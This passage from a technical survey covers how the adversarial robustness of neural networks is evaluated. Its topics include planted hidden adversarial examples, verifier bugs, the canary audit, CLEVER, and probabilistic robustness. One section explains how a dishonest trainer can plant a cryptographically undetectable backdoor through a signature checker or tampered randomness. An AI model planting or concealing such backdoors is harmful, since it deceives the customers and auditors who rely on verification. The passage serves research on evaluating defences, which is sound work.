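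The two parts conflict, since one requires an error inside the ball and the other removes errors there. Two changes made the combination work:

- **A small margin.** The usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the wrong label's lead, which makes the planted point easier to find. With cross-entropy, an average of 0 to 1.2 of the ten planted examples stayed hidden, depending on the network. With the capped margin, 5.8 to 10 did.
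- **A memory of earlier attacks.** Training on only the newest PGD points tended to undo what the network had learned from older ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the points from the last 300 epochs together. With a memory of one or ten epochs, no planted example stayed hidden.

They then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps for PGD. For 206 of the 260 inputs with a planted example, neither attack found any adversarial example in the ball. On ten of the 26 networks, the attacks found none for any of the 20 inputs, ten of which had planted examples. Attack accuracy on each of these networks was therefore 100%, while robust accuracy was at most 50%, even though the inputs had at most 75 values and PGD took five million steps on each.

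### False proofs in established verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the inputs with hidden adversarial examples, allowing 100 seconds for each. Every "robust" answer on these inputs is wrong. The table shows the number of wrong answers for the three kinds of network where there were any. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function used in place of the ReLU.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 inputs) | Tanh (18 inputs) | Vision transformers (20 inputs) |
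|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across its input and outputs the mean of the values in the window at each position. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect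 the connection to an external solver.

These were programming errors, unlike the rounding problems described earlier, and they affected only certain types of layer. No verifier gave a false proof on the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. This is somewhat reassuring about the exact results in earlier sections, most of which come from such networks, although other verifiers or versions produced them.

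The benchmark can miss smaller bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made two verifiers' bounds too narrow on four of the networks. The first false proof appeared only when they had shrunk the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. This is probably because a correct verifier usually runs out of time on these networks, and a small error isn't enough to turn a timeout into a proof.

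The planted examples are also unlike anything in a photograph classifier, because each input is 10 to 75 random numbers and the network has to memorise arbitrary labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the average distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified point on two networks, and found 0.00026 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.00073 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. An attack therefore has to reach a very thin region near the edge of the ball. PGD's misses on Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks were also concentrated near the edge, but those networks had no planted examples.

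The size limit has since eased. Ladner and colleagues list a version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 input values. They also changed how the competition judges adversarial examples close to the decision boundary, where rounding can decide the label. An example must now lie exactly inside the ball. It no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof if it changes the label only when the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's outputs.

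### Hiding examples from every efficient attack

SoundnessBench hides its examples from two particular attacks, and a better attack might find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a much stronger result under standard cryptographic assumptions. A dishonest company hired to train a classifier can keep a secret key that lets it change any input slightly and get the output it wants, while no polynomial-time test reveals the backdoor.

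Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's normal output if the signature is valid. In an image, for example, the signature could occupy the lowest binary digit of some colour values, so adding it changes no value by more than 1/255.

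This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who can read all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If the original was perfectly robust, every input now has an adversarial example, yet every efficient attack will fail. Robust accuracy is then zero, while attack accuracy equals clean accuracy. However, someone who inspects the network may notice the signature checker.

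The second construction hides the backdoor from inspection too. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The company runs the customer's training method correctly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. For hidden units that compute cosines, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption many modern encryption schemes also rely on. A version for ReLUs assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

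An undetectable backdoor would also limit verifiers. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. A sound verifier can never prove a backdoored network robust. If an efficient one could regularly prove the honest networks robust, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. So no efficient, sound verifier could regularly prove the honest networks robust, even though they are. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. The argument does not apply to certified training, where fast verifiers do produce proofs.

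*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, with backdoors that no test can detect, however much computation it uses. Exact verification with unlimited time would still find every adversarial example, but this would not reveal the backdoor if honest networks have such examples too and the key only makes them easy to find.

### What planted examples say about ordinary training

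One objection is that all these networks are artificial. Photograph classifiers are not normally trained to contain a signature checker, and leaderboard entries usually come from groups that want their networks to be robust. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves describe their backdoors as qualitatively different from naturally occurring adversarial examples, because using the backdoors requires a secret key.

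SoundnessBench gives the objection some support. With a memory of one epoch, its second loss term is ordinary adversarial training, and no planted example stayed hidden. If examples are that hard to hide on purpose, ordinary training seems unlikely to hide many by accident. But the experiment counted only planted examples in tiny networks, so it can't show how many unplanted ones remain hidden in a large network.

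Hidden adversarial examples also occur in networks where nobody planted them. On the small networks verified earlier, BaB-Attack found some that long PGD runs had missed, though only for a small share of the unresolved images. Nobody knows the share on a large network. Adversarial training may even make such examples more likely, since it doesn't directly train the network against the ones that PGD misses.

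Planted examples are therefore good for finding faulty attacks and verifiers. They also show that a long search can find nothing even when an image has an adversarial example. They give no estimate of how often this happens on networks without planted examples. This limitation matters least for the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which changes only the last layer of the real defence and evaluates only the attack.

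### The canary audit of November 2026

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted wrong labels instead of adversarial examples. Their main experiments use ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They took 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) and replaced each true label with the wrong class that an earlier network had ranked highest. They call these relabelled images canaries. To choose them, they estimated the smallest margin in each image's ball from the margin and its gradient,

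$$m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

and picked the images with the lowest values, which are likely to be near a decision boundary.

After adversarial training with Mądry and colleagues' method, the network gave 67.40% of the canaries their false label. A 20-step PGD attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ then moved 91.10% of these learned canaries back to their true label. On ordinary test images, the standard attack success rate was only 36.82%. The table includes two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES.

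| Training | Attack success on test images | Canaries that took the false label | Learned canaries flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation leaves systematic failures unobserved, but the two success rates describe different images and attacks in opposite directions. The standard attack starts from a test image that the network classifies correctly and looks for an error, while the canary attack starts from a training image that the network gets wrong and looks for the correct answer. The network correctly labels the point that the canary attack finds, so that point is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A standard evaluation would have counted a misclassified starting image as a failure before any attack began.

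In a control experiment, they matched each canary with a training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin, but left its label alone. The network assigned 119 of these 500 images to the class that the earlier network had ranked highest among the wrong ones. PGD moved 118 of the 119 (99.16%) to the true label, with a smaller average change than for the canaries (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). A high success rate therefore doesn't require relabelling, since images that the network only just gets wrong are easy to move back either way.

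The rate also depends on how firmly the network learns the false label. In a separate experiment, Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary into the training set instead of one. The share of canaries that took the false label rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and PGD could flip back 35.88% of those, down from 65.60%.

The standard score and the canary result can both be correct. The network in the first row of the table had an accuracy of 51.31% under PGD, which is consistent with many images being close to a decision boundary. To show that this score is too high, an attack would have to find adversarial examples for test images on which PGD failed, and the canary audit doesn't include that search. The score is probably somewhat too high anyway, because 20 steps of PGD is a weak attack.

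For certified networks, the audit could have directly contradicted the published claims, since a single label change inside a certified radius would refute a certificate. Jung and Szyller tested one network with randomized smoothing and one with certified training, and found no such change. The test was fairly easy to pass because the canaries' certified radii were small. For the smoothed network, they averaged 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

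## What follows from a failed attack

Imagine a paper reporting that 70% of the test images survived an attack and concluding that the network is 70% robust. The report describes the outcome of one search, while the conclusion is about how the network will behave in use. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. If a surviving image had an adversarial example, the attack would have found it.
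2. The test images represent the ones the network will meet later.
3. The perturbation ball contains the changes that matter.
4. The network in use is the one that the researchers tested.

### Missed adversarial examples

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study paraphrases that fool classifiers of financial text. They point out that a failed finite search, unlike a successful one, is informative only if the candidates cover the neighbourhood closely enough.

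For images, such a covering condition is easy to state. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ times the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two points, and every point in the ball lies within $r$ of a tested one. If every tested margin exceeds $Lr$, the ball contains no adversarial example, and the failed search proves this. But even with $r = \varepsilon/2$, covering a full CIFAR-10 ball takes at least $2^{3072}$ points, or about $10^{925}$, while attacks visit a few thousand.

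The premise therefore has to rest on how often similar attacks have missed on similar networks. Say the network in the example gets 10% of the unaltered images wrong and the attack breaks another 20%. If the attack misses a share $m$ of the correctly classified images that have adversarial examples, it overstates robust accuracy by

$$20 \times \frac{m}{1 - m} \ \text{percentage points}$$

PGD's miss rate $m$ ranged from 11% to 43% on the four small MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues, but $m$ is unknown for large networks. At those rates, the measured 70% would overstate robust accuracy by 2.5 to 15.1 points, and the true figure would be between 67.5% and 54.9%. If the attack missed nothing, as happened with the longest attacks on one small CIFAR-10 network, 70% would be exact.

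### Sampling error

The second premise has a standard error formula. If a share $p$ of $N$ randomly drawn images survives, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 images. With 10,000 images it is 0.9 points, so the interval runs from 69.1% to 70.9%.

This interval is for attack accuracy, the share of all similar images that the network would still classify correctly under the same attack. It doesn't account for how much attack accuracy overstates robust accuracy. On the small MNIST network tested at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, PGD left an accuracy of 60.78% on 10,000 images, which gives an interval from 59.8% to 61.7%. The exact robust accuracy on the same images was 51.02%. That is 9.8 points below the estimate, about ten times the margin of error. Testing a million images would have shrunk the margin to 0.1 points without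 correcting the overestimate.

In the first example, the top of the interval, 70.9%, is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample, but the bottom, 69.1%, is not a lower bound.

The formula also assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images, and a larger sample doesn't correct for a new camera or different weather. Robustness can differ a lot even between two sets of images from one collection. In the PRBench comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 49.46% under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10's test images, and 25 points higher on its training images. That gap comes from overfitting, and developers who tune a network on the test images risk overfitting slightly to those too, which would inflate the published score.

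### Changes outside the ball and changes to the network

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but at an edge between black and white it changes some colour values by 255 steps. The shifted image therefore lies far outside a ball of radius 8/255, and a robustness score for that ball does not measure how the model handles such changes.

The score also applies only to one set of weights running in one program. Retraining the network, storing its weights with fewer digits or adding a preprocessing step produces a different classifier. The evaluation therefore has to be repeated after every change, which is slow if the attack has to be redesigned each time. Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits have an advantage here because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) emphasises, their guarantee can be computed on the deployed model.

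These premises are harder to state for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, treat small changes to images as the well-defined case and note that it remains largely unsolved. Language models have no formal definition of a harmful answer, researchers rarely limit what the attacker may type, and gradients are less useful for searching over discrete text. Companies also update many of these models without announcing it, so it can be unclear which version a published result describes.

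### The CLEVER score

Several statistical methods try to do without the premise that the attack would have succeeded. CLEVER, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a correctly classified image and a wrong class $j$, the bound is

$$\min\left(\frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j},\ R\right)$$

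where $L_j$ is the steepest slope of $f_y - f_j$ anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the slope at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The lead of the true class can't shrink faster than $L_j$ allows, so an exact $L_j$ would turn the formula into a proof. But finding the steepest slope is another worst-case search over the ball.

CLEVER replaces that search with an extrapolation. It computes gradients at 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the distribution of such maxima can converge to only three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as $L_j$. It repeats this for each wrong class and reports the smallest result. The computation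 is feasible for ImageNet networks.

Weng and colleagues checked the scores against attacks. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the distance at which an attack had succeeded for up to 25% of the images. On two other networks this happened for at most 4%. Each of these attacks disproved the score as a lower bound, although Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. The $\ell_\infty$ scores never exceeded the attack distances, but the average scores were at most about a third of the average attack distances, which left much more room for a score to be too high without an attack exposing it.

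Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary network. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant.

CLEVER's theory requires the network's steepest slope to be finite, which excludes networks whose output jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps take up a billionth of the range of a single input, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them. The reverse Weibull curve may fit the sampled slopes very well, but it can't reveal a steep region that no sample hit. Goodfellow also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can cause the same failure without any warning.

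*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that random sampling is likely to reach points outside small masked regions. For layers with no useful derivative, it uses the smooth approximation from BPDA. This works if the user knows which layers those are, and an adaptive attack needs the same knowledge.

### The misclassified share of a ball

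In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead measure the probability that a random point in the ball is misclassified. If that probability is large, plain sampling is enough to estimate it.

Very small shares require a method called multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones.

1. Draw 10,000 random points and find the tenth of them with the lowest margins.
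2. Copy these points until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by a random walk that never raises its margin above the cut-off.
3. Repeat with a new, lower cut-off. Each round multiplies the estimated share by a tenth.
4. Stop when the cut-off reaches zero, or when the estimate falls below a preset minimum, and in that case report zero.

If eight full rounds are followed by a final round in which the cut-off reaches zero and 40% of the points have a negative margin, the estimate is $0.1^8 \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-9}$.

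Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network with six inputs. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about three minutes per property and missed eight. The splitting method also ran on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters.

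The minimum matters more for images. In an MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues set it at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. An adversarial region that spans half the permitted range of each of the 784 pixels takes up only about $10^{-236}$ of the ball, so its share would count as zero, even though following a gradient might lead straight to it. Webb and colleagues intend their method for failures that arise by chance. They acknowledge that it may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, because the nearest adversarial example then matters more than how common such examples are.

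*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on such probabilities that hold with certainty. Its program took an average of 21 seconds on a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where an earlier one took 33 minutes. But the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. So in the worst case, proving what share of a ball is adversarial is no easier than proving that the ball contains no adversarial examples.

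### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turns this share into a score for a whole test set. An image counts as probabilistically robust if the network correctly labels at least a fraction $1 - \rho$ of the points in the image's ball. With $\rho = 0.01$, up to 1% of the ball may be adversarial.

The score can differ enormously from robust accuracy. The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

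| Training | Clean accuracy | After PGD | Probabilistically robust, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The network with the highest probabilistic score has the lowest accuracy under PGD. Making $\rho$ smaller doesn't necessarily close the gap, because in high dimensions tolerating even a tiny share of errors is a different requirement from tolerating none. Robey and colleagues prove this for two classes with normally distributed data and $\ell_2$ balls. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, the best linear classifier's extra error over ordinary classification shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but doesn't shrink at $\rho = 0$.

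Researchers have since disagreed about which training method is best for this measure. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually produced higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. They also argue that Robey and colleagues should have excluded images that the network misclassifies before any change. Excluding them reverses the ranking in the table, since dividing each score by clean accuracy gives 97.6% for the adversarially trained network and 94.4% for the one trained for probabilistic robustness. Both scores are valid, but the undivided score measures the share of images that the network handles reliably under noise, while the divided one isolates the effect of the noise.

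In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) adapt adversarial training to probabilistic robustness by deriving a lower bound on it. Raising that bound leads to a weighted loss in which the most damaging examples count least. If two adversarial examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at the simplest setting, whereas worst-case training would put all the weight on the second. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) instead addresses evaluation, using a measure called tower robustness that covers the whole data distribution and has statistical upper and lower bounds.

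The one-input network from earlier sections shows how these quantities differ. Its margin is $0.45 - \max(0, x) + \max(0, 2x - 1)$ on a ball from −1 to 1. The second column is for the same network with its input rounded to the nearest 0.1.

| Quantity | Plain network | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | no | no |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CLEVER score, with R = 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
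| Random PGD starts that succeed, step size 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| Misclassified share of the ball | 5% | 5% |
| Probabilistically robust at ρ = 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Probabilistically robust at ρ = 0.01 | no | no |

Both gradient-based methods give misleading results under rounding, while the sampled share stays the same. Measures based on random sampling therefore avoid gradient masking, but at $\rho = 0.1$ they accept a network with an adversarial example.

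### The case for accepting only proofs

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks that break them. Developers have to release a classifier before they know which attacks it will face, and a proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Classifiers that scored well against existing attacks have often scored far worse against later ones.

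A proof still depends on the other three premises. A proof computed during use applies to the image the network receives, so if someone has already altered a photograph to make the network misclassify it, the network may certify the wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add, in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they get.

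Accepting only proofs does more harm when choosing a network. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, anyone who does so must choose the network trained with AD-CERT instead of its adversarially trained teacher, even though the teacher's clean accuracy is about 20 points higher. The teacher also leads by 5.3 points under attack, so it is more robust too if AutoAttack overstates its robustness by less than that. Later attacks have lowered AutoAttack's scores for several similar networks by only a fraction of a point, which suggests but does not prove that the teacher is the better choice.

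### The case for strong attacks

Attacks can test the networks that people use, and real adversaries also have to search for adversarial examples. An example that no feasible search can find does little harm, so accuracy under the strongest known attack may measure the danger better than robust accuracy does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists reasons for testing that don't involve security. One is to measure progress in machine learning separately from ordinary accuracy, and a consistent upper bound on robust accuracy can be good enough for that.

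This argument is weakest where an adversary has advantages over the tester. Someone who wants one particular image misread can use as much computation on it as a researcher spreads over 10,000 images. Attackers also act after the defence is public, so they can design an attack for it that the original tests didn't include. Whoever planted a backdoor already has the key and doesn't need to search for an input that works.

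### The case against the small ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the target itself. They argue that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" that match no specific security concern. Their alternative is to start from what an attacker can do, and they distinguish five cases:

- The attacker receives an image and may make only changes that nobody could notice.
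- The attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives.
- The attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input.
- The attacker may submit anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat.
- The attacker may submit anything at all.

The small ball represents the first case, which is hard to find in practice. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. An attacker who may submit any photograph doesn't need perturbations either. If the classifier's clean accuracy is 90%, the attacker will on average need to try about ten ordinary photographs to find one that it misclassifies.

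The usual reply is that robustness in the ball is a minimum requirement. Rando and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition that allowed researchers to compare methods. It is necessary whenever the attacker can make any change in the ball. The pirate can crop the image but could also change each pixel slightly, so accuracy against the pirate can't be higher than robust accuracy. If accuracy under attack is low, both are low. Even if it is high, the model may still fail on cropped images.

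The reply doesn't hold for every attacker. Someone who puts on make-up to fool a face-recognition camera can't set each pixel separately, so they can't produce many of the images in the ball, but they can produce many outside it. Accuracy against that person could therefore be higher or lower than robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues criticise only work that claims a security purpose, not studies of small perturbations with other aims, such as understanding how networks generalise.
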